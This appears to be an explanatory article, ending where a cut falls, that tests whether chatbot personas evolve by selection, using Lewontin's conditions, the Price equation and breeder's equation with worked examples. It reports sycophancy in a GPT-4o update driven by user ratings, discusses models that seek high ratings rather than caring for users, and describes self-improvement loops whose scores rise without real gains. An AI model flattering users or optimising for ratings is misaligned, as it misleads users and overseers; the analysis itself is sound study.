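# Variation, selection and inheritance as a model of which AI personas survive

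## What a persona is and what evolution by selection requires

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude each have a persona, a fairly stable character that shows in their tone, their warmth, their habits of agreeing or objecting, and the way they speak about themselves. Developers make many versions of a persona, release some, and eventually withdraw most of those. Several writers on AI have proposed that this process resembles evolution. On this view, personas that keep users coming back stay in service and pass their traits to later models, while the others disappear. Chatbots should then drift over the years towards whatever makes people return, including flattery, even if no developer intends to make them flatter users.

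What happened to GPT-4o makes the idea somewhat appealing at first glance. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 but, Futurism reported, restored it for paying subscribers within a day, after users protested. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 social media posts from the backlash and found that some users had built the model into their work and some were deeply attached to it emotionally.

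### The claim as forum writers put it

Most early statements of the idea come from internet forums, and they do not all describe the same process. *Selection Pressures on LM Personas* describes selection through public text. A language model (LM) can produce many characters. People post its outputs online and discuss the striking ones, developers collect that text to train new models, and users come to expect the characters they have read about. Characters that attract attention should therefore become more common. The post's example is "Nova", a name that chatbots tend to adopt when telling users they want to go on existing. The post contrasts Nova with an imagined "Stella", who has the same beliefs but asks the user to delete the conversation and never mention it. Stella might already exist, but hardly anyone would hear of her, and little text about her would reach the next model.

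The post's evidence is that users later got Meta's LLaMA models to produce "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. If that is right, a persona can spread from one company's product to another's through text alone. This is evidence that personas can be copied, but it doesn't show whether Sydney outcompeted any other persona.

Another version of the claim, and the most relevant one here, is that personas evolve through companies' decisions. It appears in the comments on Raymond Douglas's essay *Persona Parasitology*, which applies the biology of parasites to personas that spread between users and models. One commenter objected that personas "simply do not evolve according to Darwinian natural selection". Another replied that "Darwin still applies" because popular models bring their makers more resources, and the makers use similar methods and data for the next models.

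A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* was not persuaded by the evolutionary model and gave two reasons. The first is that computers copy a model's weights (the numbers inside the network that fix its behaviour) without errors, so copying supplies no mutations for selection to work on. This is true, but it matters less than it seems to because new variants come from further training. The second and better reason is that companies have designers. The commenter wrote that anyone who wants to know what GPT-4o's successors will be like should look at the goals of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A rough test of the evolutionary model is therefore whether a record of which personas kept their users helps to predict the next persona better than the developer's stated aims alone.

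### How developers make a persona

Training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that good prediction requires the network to model the people in the text. For example, the network needs some representation of a man's motives to continue a story well in which a former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he wants himself. A pretrained network can therefore produce many characters, none of which is yet the company's product. Developers can get a rough assistant from it by formatting the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant". One early method put fourteen sample conversations, in which the Assistant behaved helpfully, before the user's question.

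Post-training turns the rough assistant into a particular one. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Willison (2025), the company first fine-tunes a pretrained model on a broad set of ideal responses, adjusting the weights so that the model's answers come closer to the examples. Developers then commonly use reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored answers more likely and poorly scored ones less so. The scores can come from people, including ordinary users, or from another model. According to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's announcement about an update that flattered users too much, the company had been using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT in training.

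Companies also write down the character they want their models to have. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion to the paper by Marks and colleagues, presents the constitution as a step towards designing good role models for AI. Finally, the developer places a set of instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of every conversation, and can change it without retraining the model. Daniel Paleka's post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* points out that a single line meant for rare cases alters how the model processes every query.

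Marks and colleagues use "persona selection" to mean that training settles which of many possible characters one network will play. In their model, no variants compete for users and none leaves successors, so the model could be right and the evolutionary claim wrong, or the other way round. One piece of their evidence does bear on evolution, however. Researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it also began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this by saying that the training made a malicious character more likely, and that character's other traits appeared along with the insecure code. If traits come in bundles like this, a company that keeps the variants users return to may also get traits that nobody measured.

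All of this can happen many times under one product name. Below, a variant is one of several candidate versions of a model that a developer makes and compares, before or after release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a longer account of the flattering update, OpenAI counts five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year of its launch. They focused on personality and helpfulness, and each involved new post-training, so two people who say they loved GPT-4o may have loved somewhat different things. Changes outside the major updates are even more frequent. Paleka counted five announced changes affecting his use of ChatGPT in October 2025, and 92 changes in the same month to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

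Even a single variant may not behave like one consistent character. In *LLM assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent* (2026), the blogger nostalgebraist writes that recent assistants seem less coherent as characters than older ones did. This is one experienced reader's impression, not a measurement, but if it is correct, a statement such as "this variant is warmer" has to refer to an average over many conversations.

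### Tests, retention and retirement

Developers often decide between variants with an A/B test. They give a new variant to a random sample of users, leave the others on the current one, and compare the two groups on some measure. If the new variant does better, they give it to everyone.

A common measure is retention, the share of users who come back after a given time. If 1,000 people use a chatbot on a Monday and 400 of them use it again a week later, its one-week retention is 40 per cent. Paleka thinks retention and engagement are probably the main measures for chatbots, since helpfulness is harder to measure and less directly tied to quarterly earnings. This is an inference from how consumer software companies generally work, supported by OpenAI's purchase of the testing company Statsig in September 2025, and is not based on inside information. Retention can rise for good or bad reasons.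 A variant can keep people by answering more questions correctly, but also by sycophancy, which means agreeing with them and flattering them at the expense of accuracy, or by ending every answer with another question.

Paleka writes that if updates were random mutations, A/B testing would be a form of evolutionary optimisation, because only the updates that improved retention would survive. He doubts that such testing had done much to shape chatbots by the time he wrote, because each test yields only one bit of information, a yes or no, about a whole bundle of changes. Five updates a month would yield sixty bits a year. A developer who picked the best of sixteen candidates each time would get four bits per choice, still very little next to the millions of examples that go into training. On its own, this is a good reason to expect weak effects from A/B tests, but it doesn't apply to user ratings,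 which enter training directly and in large numbers.

Retirement is the developer's withdrawal of a model from an app or from its programming interface (API), which other software uses to send the model requests. The two withdrawals can happen at different times. Fortune (2026) described users who were trying to preserve GPT-4o by setting up their own version through the API, which was still open, and using the original to train it. Unlike extinction, retirement can also be reversed, as when OpenAI removed the flattering update and restored an earlier GPT-4o. Which personas count as having survived therefore depends on where and when one looks.

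### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the standard short statement of what evolution by natural selection requires. It has three principles: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour; different variants survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to future generations. He wrote that the population will change as long as all three hold.

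He meant the principles to apply well beyond animals and plants, and one of his examples is an experiment with RNA in a test tube. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed an enzyme that copies RNA with the chemical building blocks of RNA and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme sometimes made mistakes, so the tube soon held different types of molecules, which is *variation*. Among personas, the variation comes from the successive post-trained versions of GPT-4o, some of which were more flattering than others.

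*Differential fitness* appeared when the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying. The original RNA then took 4.1 minutes to double in number, while one mutant took 2.0 minutes. In just over eight minutes, the original could double twice and the mutant about four times, so the ratio of mutant to original grew roughly fourfold. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. Fitness therefore depends on the environment as well as the variant. A persona variant's fitness is how much it contributes to what the developer later deploys, either by staying in service or by shaping its successors. A flattering variant might be selected if the company measures return visits but not if it measures correct answers.

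The mutant RNA showed *heredity*, because its copies were mutants too and the experimenters could grow pure cultures of the new type. A persona would show heredity if a warm model's conversations went into the next model's training data and made that model warmer than it would otherwise have been. This would count because Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and expressly allowed for cultural transmission. He also didn't require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster.

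Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, notes that fitness itself need not be heritable, although Lewontin's third principle seems to require it. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller on average even if height no longer affects who reproduces. Similarly, flattery could spread from one model to the next in a single round of selection and bring no advantage afterwards. Godfrey-Smith also points out that parents and offspring only have to be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations.

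His discussion of culling is harder to reconcile with the popular version of the claim. He imagines a population of two types in which one type dies of disease at a higher rate and nobody reproduces. The proportions change, but he is largely inclined to call culling on its own only a part of evolution by natural selection. A company that retired every cold persona and then built its next model from unrelated data and a new specification would only be culling. Evidence that developers keep the personas users like therefore supports only half of the claim. The other half is that the kept personas make their successors more like them than they would otherwise have been, and outcry over a retirement cannot establish that.

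### Two doubts about the comparison

In natural selection, variants leave more or fewer descendants because of how they fare in their surroundings, and nobody picks the parents to obtain a trait. Selection is artificial when a breeder decides which animals or plants reproduce. Godfrey-Smith does not consider this distinction theoretically important within biology, because preference and choice also play a causal role in many cases of "natural" selection.

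Calling the process artificial selection therefore does not rule it out as evolution, but two doubts remain. The first is that there have been few generations. A chatbot line has a handful of major models, and even counting each large update as a generation gives only about five for GPT-4o's first year. The second is that selection may be too weak to have much effect in so few generations. Strong selection can act quickly. In Lewontin's example from the evening primrose, one type of pollen has an advantage of 2.7 to 1 over another, and the weaker type's gene would become ten times rarer in only 2.3 generations if nothing opposed the process. Nobody has shown that users' preferences act on personas nearly as strongly or consistently.

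The other doubt is that developers neither make nor choose variants blindly. Variation is blind when it arises without regard to which variants will succeed, as copying errors in RNA do. Developers make variants with a purpose, and they can reject one that users prefer. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o even though the users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition between developers still produces natural selection among AI systems. Godfrey-Smith gives some support to the general point, since he holds that Darwinian evolution can work on directed variation, even when it is directed towards what is useful. But he adds that selection may then explain less of the result. For example, if a company trains for warmth and every candidate comes out warm, an A/B test can do little to select for warmth, and the next model is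 warm mainly because its makers wanted it to be.

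## The model stated formally: units, survival and the Price equation

A model may be warm because users kept returning to warm variants or because its makers asked for warmth, and in practice both happen. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, can divide a change in warmth between these two causes. The arithmetic is short, but it requires a list of ancestors, a list of descendants and a record of which ancestors contributed to which descendants. These lists are hard to draw up because people mean several different things when they say that a persona survived.

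### What is supposed to survive

The most literal candidate for the unit of survival is the weights, a file that survives as long as anyone keeps a copy. If a company stops serving a model but keeps the file, the model has survived by this standard, even if nobody ever talks to it again.

A served snapshot is the combination of weights and system prompt that users get on a particular day. It survives as long as the company offers it. By this standard, OpenAI's updates had already ended several snapshots of GPT-4o before the retirement that caused the protests.

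A persona can outlast its snapshot if the same character appears on different weights. The users who tried to train their own copy of GPT-4o were hoping for this. Whether they succeeded depends on how similar two characters must be to count as the same one, which is a matter of judgement.

Finally, there are traits, such as warmth. Each model has some amount of a trait, and the average across models rises or falls, so a trait doesn't live or die as a persona does. Average warmth could rise in the same year that every persona users had grown attached to disappeared. Someone counting personas would then report that the warm ones had died out, while someone measuring traits would report that warmth had increased.

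*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats the whole trained model, with its weights frozen, as the organism. Reproduction then means fine-tuning, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) or training the next generation. For personas, it makes sense to keep most of this definition but treat the served snapshot as the individual, since users compare snapshots and companies withdraw them. Warmth is then a trait that each snapshot has to some degree, as each animal has a height.

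### Staying in service and leaving descendants

If snapshots are the individuals, a snapshot can succeed either by staying in service for years or by shaping the models that come after it. A company might keep an old model running for loyal subscribers but never train anything on its conversations. It might also retire a model after a few months, having already trained a successor on its outputs.

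Philosophers of biology disagree about whether persistence alone is enough for natural selection. Frédéric Bouchard thinks it can be, and one of his main examples is the quaking aspen. An aspen can spread by seed, but it also sends out runners that grow into what look like new trees but are branches of the same plant. Papale (2021), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, quotes Bouchard's account of groves that survive this way for thousands of years, the largest covering more than 100 acres. Bouchard considers such a grove an evolutionary success because it has lasted and taken ground from its competitors, whether or not it has offspring.

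Papale thinks the aspen example still involves reproduction. Trunks produce new trunks that can vary, so the grove is itself a population of reproducing trunks. Running a chatbot on more servers is a poor match, since the copies don't vary. Where nothing reproduces, the population can only shrink. Selection can then explain why some kinds outlast others, but it can hardly explain where a new trait came from, because the population will probably be gone before its members accumulate improvements. Pierre Bourrat used simple computer models in *From survivors to replicators* (2014) to argue that selection does act on populations whose members survive but don't reproduce, though he too holds that complex adaptations generally need reproduction.

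W. Ford Doolittle has also defended selection by survival. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, quotes Doolittle's description of its simplest form, selection in a shrinking population of individuals that neither reproduce nor compete. Arthur calls this a progressive sieve. If you pour gravel through a series of finer and finer meshes, only the smallest stones reach the bottom, but the finest mesh alone would have let through the same stones. Doolittle is mostly concerned with whole branches of the tree of life, which keep changing while they persist, and Arthur accepts that selection can build something in that case.

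The sieve accurately describes some of what companies do. Suppose a company launches ten variants and each month withdraws the one that keeps the fewest users. After nine months one variant is left. If warmth helps to keep users, the survivor is probably a warm one. But its warmth hasn't changed since launch, and the company has not produced a variant warmer than the warmest of the original ten.

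Arthur proposes that selection can accumulate gains without reproduction, and even without a population, if the entity keeps changing. He illustrates this with a combination lock of 23 letter wheels, adapted from Richard Dawkins. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second can expect to wait about 10²⁵ years for the right phrase, but only about ten minutes if they leave each wheel alone once it shows the right letter. There is only one lock and it has no offspring, but it can accumulate correct letters because it varies at random, some states last longer than others, and changes don't wipe out earlier gains faster than new ones arrive. Arthur calls the point where losses start to outpace gains the "error threshold".

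ChatGPT's default persona looks a little like such a lock. OpenAI changes it, keeps some changes and reverses others, such as the flattering update. On Arthur's account, that could be cumulative selection on a single persona, with no need to say which model is the parent of which. However, his account requires the changes to be random, and OpenAI's are not. The error threshold may also be a problem. If each round of post-training rebuilt the character from scratch, whatever users had liked about the previous one would be lost, and nothing would accumulate.

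Mathieu Charbonneau offers another account of selection that doesn't require parents, and it may suit chatbots better. As Papale explains, Charbonneau argues that reproduction matters because it supplies a population with new members and preserves the results of earlier selection, which he calls memory. Other processes can have the same effects. Papale's example is the biologist Joan Roughgarden's model of animals and their microbes. Animals with more helpful microbes multiply more, but all the microbes then go into a common pool, and each new animal receives a random sample from it. No animal inherits its microbes from a particular parent, yet helpful microbes still become more common.

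Training text can work as a pool of this kind. Conversations from many chatbots, including competitors', end up on the internet, and the next model learns from a sample of them. A persona that produced a lot of that text could influence later personas without being the parent of any of them. So a persona theory needs some form of memory, but not strict parentage.

### Dalla Riva's conditions, applied to personas

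Dalla Riva states more exactly than the forum writers do when a set of AI models would evolve. He studies which differences between states of the world a model can tell apart, and he calls the model's way of grouping those states its encoding. In his theory, a model's fitness falls as its excess loss rises, where excess loss is how far its predictions fall short of the best possible ones. Because the theory isn't about personas, applying it to them means replacing the encoding with warmth and accurate prediction with something like retention.

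His Proposition 43 gives four conditions under which model lineages form a Darwinian population. Descendant models must inherit substantial structure from their parents, such as weights, architecture, training recipe or data. Lineages must vary because of inherited changes. Developers must be more likely to keep, copy or build on a lineage the more successful it is in deployment. And success must depend on how the whole model performs.

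The AI industry plausibly meets all four conditions for models, but personas may not meet them. Two models can share an architecture and a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces) and still have completely different manners, so a model can inherit its predecessor's structure without inheriting its warmth. The condition about whole-model performance even works against the popular version of the claim. If a company keeps a model because it writes good code cheaply, the model's personality spreads with it, and that spread is weak evidence of what users like in a personality.

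Proposition 44 adds five conditions that must hold for the standard mathematics of evolving populations to apply. In that mathematics, each step produces a new generation. Each member's parent is chosen at random, with fitter parents more likely to be chosen, and the member copies that parent with occasional changes. Most of these conditions are hard for personas to meet.

Each lineage's encoding must stay frozen while the lineage competes. Dalla Riva shows that prompts can't enlarge the set of things a frozen network can tell apart. Prompts can easily change the network's manner, though, so a company that rewrites the system prompt halfway through a test has changed the persona even if the weights are the same.

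The theory also assumes that developers choose parents in proportion to fitness. In an A/B test, however, only the winner becomes a parent, even if another variant does almost as well. This makes selection stronger than the theory assumes, but in the same direction.

Offspring must resemble their parents except for mutations, and a rule must give the probability of each kind of mutation. The next generation must also depend only on the present one, a requirement that rollbacks break. When OpenAI restored an earlier GPT-4o, the next ChatGPT persona came from an archived model, not from one then in general use. Counting archived models as part of the population could repair the theory, but then almost no variant would ever die out.

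The remaining requirement is that a model's fitness depends only on its own performance, not on which rivals it has. This is doubtful for anything people choose between. Suppose a warm persona keeps 60 per cent of its users when every rival is curt, but only 45 per cent when the rivals are warm too. Warmth then loses its advantage as it spreads, and the market may settle on a mixture of warm and curt chatbots. Dalla Riva thinks mild dependence does little harm over a short period. Strong dependence is a serious problem because it changes which models are fittest.

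The theory also requires an environment that stays roughly the same for as long as the theory is in use. Users' tastes probably change, partly because chatbots alter them. Dalla Riva discusses this as niche construction, a biologist's term for organisms changing the surroundings that select them. His example is model-written text entering later training data. Another would be people who find an ordinary assistant rude after a year of talking to a warm one.

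He is not worried about engineers improving models on purpose, because he thinks directed changes and ideas borrowed from other laboratories only speed up the search, provided the target stays the same. But he lists engineering that changes the effective objective among the serious failures. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o, which users had seemed to like, looks like an example.

Dalla Riva also ran the process with very small language models. In one experiment the inherited trait was a training recipe, specifically the share of the training text that was Lisp code with its brackets intact. Fitness depended on whether a model predicted properly bracketed code better than code with the brackets shuffled. Models trained without brackets scored −0.002 on this test, those trained with a tenth of the bracketed code scored 0.46, and those trained with all of it scored 0.78. Over 25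 generations of selection, the average share rose from 0.47 to 0.89.

The theory therefore works when an experimenter supplies the inheritance, keeps the target fixed and enforces the rule for choosing parents. The experiment can't show that companies do any of these things, and Dalla Riva writes that his assumptions are more plausible for such laboratory populations than for commercial markets. He recommends using the result to generate hypotheses and experiments.

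### Selection inside a single training run

Dalla Riva treats all of a network's training as development, comparable to an embryo growing into an animal, although training adjusts the weights millions of times and many people would call that selection. For him, selection begins only when developers choose between finished models.

The behavioral selection model describes selection during training. Mallen and Shlegeris set it out in December 2025 on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In their model, cognitive patterns within one AI, such as motivations, compete with each other. A pattern spreads if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. Reinforcement learning usually determines fitness. If raters give higher scores to flattering answers, training will strengthen any pattern that produces flattery, whatever else that pattern does.

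The last clause is important for personas because a model could give a warm answer out of something like concern for the user, or because it aims at high ratings and warmth gets them. The follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that motives which produce the same behaviour in training can lead to very different behaviour afterwards. An A/B test would also have difficulty telling such motives apart, since it compares what variants do and how users respond. The follow-up also acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection and deliberation might change its motives.

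Arthur goes further than Mallen and Shlegeris and counts ordinary neural network training as cumulative selection on the weights, with random variation coming from the random choice of training examples at each step. This comparison is weak because the training algorithm calculates which small change to the weights would reduce the error on those examples, while the person at the combination lock tries letters without knowing which will fit. Reinforcement learning is a better candidate because the model produces a range of answers and training reinforces those that score higher.

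The model does not require deciding which level is the real one. Users' preferences can act at both, through thumbs-up ratings during training and A/B tests between finished variants. But the choice of level matters, because a change that counts as selection at one level can count as something else at the other.

### The Price equation

The equation compares the average of a trait in a set of ancestors with its average in their descendants:

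Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The symbols have these meanings for chatbots:

- z is a variant's value for the trait, for example its warmth on a scale from 0 to 10.
- z̄ is the average of z over all the variants on offer, including those the company drops. Δz̄ is the descendants' average minus z̄.
- w is a variant's fitness, which here means its contribution to the successor. w̄ is the average of w over all the variants.
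- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait: the average of w times z, minus w̄ times z̄. It is positive if the warmer variants contributed more.
- Δz, without the bar, is the difference between a variant's warmth and the warmth of what descends from it.
- E means the average over all the variants. Because the equation multiplies Δz by w first, a change counts for more if it happens to the descendants of a variant that contributed a lot.

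The covariance term of the Price equation measures selection, and the other term measures transmission. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) shows how to use the equation where there are no genes. Nettle draws a link from each ancestor to each descendant it influenced, and an ancestor's fitness is the number of links from it. A descendant can have several ancestors, which is useful here because a model can learn from the outputs of several earlier models.

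For example, four variants, A, B, C and D, have warmth 2, 4, 6 and 8. The company trains one successor on four equal batches of conversations, one from C and three from D.

| Variant | Warmth (z) | Contribution (w) | w × z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| Average | 5 | 1 | 7.5 |

The covariance is 7.5 − (1 × 5) = 2.5, and dividing by the average contribution of 1 leaves it unchanged. If the successor is as warm as the average of the conversations it learned from, Δz is zero and so is the second term. Warmth then rises from 5 to 7.5, entirely through selection.

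If the developers think 7.5 is too gushing and tone down everything the successor takes from C and D by 2 points, the second term is (1 × −2 + 3 × −2)/4 = −2. Selection for warmth still contributes +2.5, so the net change is 2.5 − 2 = +0.5 and the successor has a warmth of 5.5. If they tone it down by 3 points instead, the net change is −0.5 with the same selection for warmth, and the successor, at 4.5, is colder than the average variant they started with.

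Deliberate editing enters the equation as transmission bias. It can cancel or reverse selection, and it needn't affect every contribution equally. If the developers left C's contribution alone and toned down D's by 4 points, the second term would again be −3, because D supplied three of the four batches. Editing A or B would not change the successor, since neither contributed anything.

The second term also includes unintended changes. A network trained on conversations with an average warmth of 7.5 may not have a warmth of 7.5 itself. If user ratings during post-training made the successor one point warmer, that point would also go into the transmission term, even though users' preferences had caused it. Mallen and Shlegeris would call this selection, but when the unit is a whole model, it is a change between parent and offspring. Users could therefore have had a large influence even if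 the covariance is small.

Nettle's simulations show how little one can tell about a trend's cause from the trend alone. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five in the generation before, and tracked how unpredictable their songs were. In one version, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners. In another, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, learners preferred teachers with complicated songs, but forgetting simplified the songs more than this preference complicated them. Songs became steadily simpler in all three versions, and the graphs of the trend look almost identical.

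The same could happen with chatbots. Successive models might grow warmer because users chose the warm ones or because developers kept increasing warmth. They might even grow warmer while users were choosing the cooler variants. Nettle explains that a steady trend is better evidence of selection in genetics, because DNA copying has no general tendency to push a trait in one direction and the transmission term is usually close to zero. But people who pass on songs change them in consistent directions, and developers who write specifications do the same to models on purpose.

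### Why the equation fits everything

It may seem encouraging for the evolutionary model that an equation from biology handles chatbots so easily. It shouldn't, because the equation handles everything easily. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* derives it in a form that makes the reason plain. Let q be each variant's share of the original set and q′ its share of the ancestry of the successor. The original average is the sum of q × z, and the new average is the sum of q′ × (z + Δz). Subtract one from the other and the result is

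Δz̄ = Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′Δz

where Σ means the sum over all the variants. In the example each variant starts with a share of 0.25, and the shares of the ancestry are 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.75. The first sum is −0.5 − 1 + 0 + 4 = 2.5, as before. Nobody has to assume anything about life, genes or competition to get this far. It is subtraction.

*On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* describes the equation as an identity that applies to any two sets of things separated in time or space. It would hold even if the two sets were unrelated. Suppose a new team had built the successor from unrelated data, and its warmth happened to be 7.5. An analyst who wrongly believed that it came from C and D would enter contributions of 0, 0, 1 and 3 and attribute the whole rise of 2.5 to selection. Another analyst might credit all four variants equally, in which case the covariance would be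 zero and the whole 2.5 would appear as transmission bias. The equation would balance in both cases, even though the successor inherited nothing from the four variants.

The equation therefore can't show that personas evolve. The links between ancestors and descendants have to come from another source, such as a record of which weights and conversations went into each model.

Even with the right links, chance can inflate a positive covariance, as the workshop report *Natural Selection beyond Life* notes. This is a real danger with only four variants. Contributions of 0, 0, 1 and 3 can be assigned to them in twelve ways, so if warmth had no effect, the pattern in the table would still occur one time in twelve.

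Warmth might also have played no part in the choice. If D was both the warmest variant and the fastest, and the company chose it for speed, the covariance between warmth and contribution would still be 2.5. Nettle says that selection means a covariance between trait and fitness. *Price's equation made clear* is stricter and holds that every kind of selection can appear as a covariance, but not every covariance amounts to selection. The stricter reading is safer for personas, because people who say that users select for warmth are making a causal claim. Testing that claim would take an experiment that varied warmth and held speed constant.

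The equation also does not predict anything. It takes the descendants' traits as an input, so it can be applied only once the successor exists. The next round may have a different covariance and a different amount of editing. To make a forecast, we would also have to assume how much of the difference between the chosen variants and the rest will reappear in the next model.

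## What selection can do in a few generations

Animal breeders call this share heritability, and they use it in a short formula, the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the difference between a trait's average among the chosen variants and its average among all the available variants, and h² is heritability. R is the response, the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. Unlike the Price equation, this one can be used to forecast that change.

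How much selection can change chatbots depends on the number of rounds, the number of variants in each round and how accurately the developer measures them. After five rounds, a line of models could have changed enormously or hardly at all, so having few generations doesn't by itself prevent chatbots from evolving.

### Working the equation through

Suppose a developer makes ten variants whose warmth, on a scale from 0 to 10, follows a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. About two-thirds of such variants would score between 4 and 6. The warmest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so here it scores 6.54. The developer builds the next ten variants from it. With a heritability of 0.5, they keep half of its lead and average 5.77. Five such rounds add 5 × 0.5 × 1.54 = 3.85, which raises the average to 8.85. Fewer than one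 in a thousand sets of ten like the first would contain even one variant that warm.

This result depends on generous assumptions. It assumes that the developer selects for warmth itself and measures it perfectly. It also assumes that each new set of ten varies as much around its new average as the first set did around its own, which becomes implausible near the top of the scale. Without new variation, the process is the sieve described earlier and stops at 6.54. Heritability stays at 0.5 throughout, which is an illustrative figure, not a measured one. Finally, the result assumes that nobody deliberately edits the successors. A developer who lowered the warmth of every new generation by 0.77 would cancel the whole response to selection.

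Companies are more likely to select for something like retention. If retention and warmth have a correlation of 0.3 across variants, the variant that keeps the most users is only 0.3 × 1.54 = 0.46 standard deviations warmer than average. Half of that difference carries over each round, so five rounds raise warmth by about 1.2, from 5 to 6.2. The calculation assumes the relation is linear at every level of warmth, which is doubtful, since people who like a warm chatbot may find a much warmer one cloying.

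### More variants or more rounds

Each extra variant helps less than the one before. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the breeder's equation to AI systems that rewrite their own instructions. In its calculations, the best of four candidates is expected to be 1.03 standard deviations above the mean and the best of sixteen 1.77, so quadrupling the number of candidates less than doubles the lead. The best of a hundred is only about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

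A developer who can test fifty variants does much better to spread them over several rounds. If all fifty compete in a single round, the best has a lead of about 2.25, and warmth rises by 1.1. Five rounds of ten raise it by 3.85, because each round starts from where the previous one ended. The complaint about few generations therefore has a real basis, since comparing more candidates at once is a poor substitute for more rounds, but even five rounds have a non-negligible effect.

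### Noise in the measurement

A developer never sees a variant's true retention, only an estimate from the users who happened to get it. Take two variants that each keep about 40 per cent of their users, tested on n users each. The standard error of the difference between them, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / n)

This comes to about 0.69 percentage points with 10,000 users in each arm of the test, and 0.07 with a million. A true difference of half a point would go undetected in the smaller test but be obvious in the larger one, if the company assigns users at random and they don't influence each other.

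How much this weakens selection depends on the number of users per variant. Suppose the variants' true retention rates have a standard deviation of half a percentage point. With 10,000 users per variant, the error in each score is about as large as the real spread, so roughly half of the winner's measured lead is luck, and warmth rises by about 0.8 over five rounds instead of about 1.2. With a million users per variant, the rise stays very close to 1.2. A company with a very large audience can therefore select on differences too small for any user to notice. But a larger sample reduces only random error. If people come back in the first week because the character is new, that effect will still inflate its retention score, however many users are in the test.

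Noise also makes developers overestimate what they have achieved. If ten variants were equally good and each had 10,000 users, the top one would still appear to beat the average by about 0.75 points. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives an upper limit for this effect in experiments on the software that surrounds a model. With 10 to 30 candidates and a single test run of each, the top candidate's score could exceed its true value by up to 0.05 to 0.06 on average, above the 0.035 threshold for accepting a change. Running each candidate four times halved the limit, bringing it below the threshold.

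Hu and Tang measured the overestimate. In each round of their experiment, a small model from Qwen, a family of openly available language models, wrote four new versions of its own instruction. The program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of test questions. The researchers also checked accuracy on 600 questions that played no part in the choice. When the program chose on 16 questions, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

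In these runs, the first rewrite often helped, but only 4 to 39 per cent of later rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace. Hu and Tang show mathematically that if all candidates are equally harmful and each round uses fresh test questions, the system slowly gets worse while every accepted change looks like a gain. Their early runs, which reused the questions, seemed to show a decline on one task, but it did not recur in the runs they had registered in advance. In those runs, the score on 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy stayed about the same. This is less alarming than a steady decline, but anyone who looked only at the score would wrongly conclude that the system had improved.

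### Drift

Even if a company measures retention perfectly, chance still affects which traits are passed on. A variant chosen as the parent of the next set passes on all its traits, including those that had nothing to do with the choice. If a company picks the fastest of four variants and it happens to be cold in manner, the next generation will tend to be cold too. Biologists call such random change drift. It is strongest when few individuals leave descendants, because with many parents the chance effects mostly cancel out.

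The table continues the example, assuming a heritability of 0.5, five rounds of selection and no measurement error. The last column gives the chance that warmth ends lower than it began, even though the company selects for retention, which favours warmth.

| Variants per round | Average rise if chosen on warmth | Average rise if chosen on retention | Chance that warmth falls anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
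| 2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 35% |
| 4 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 24% |
| 10 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 14% |
| 100 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 4% |

With two variants per round, about a third of companies would end up with a colder chatbot even though they weakly selected for warmth. Measurement noise and accidents in training would raise that share. If warmth had no effect on retention, half of the companies' chatbots would still become warmer, so one company's five successive models are very weak evidence either way. Models from several companies would be better evidence, if the companies didn't copy each other.

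### Choosing which model the next round inherits

*Selection Is Not Learning* (Yang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that write their own problems, train on their own answers, and pass the result to the next round, so that each round inherits from the one before. It examines three existing systems of this type, called R-Zero, Agent0 and Skill Self-Play. All three select problems that look useful for learning, then keep every update that training produces.

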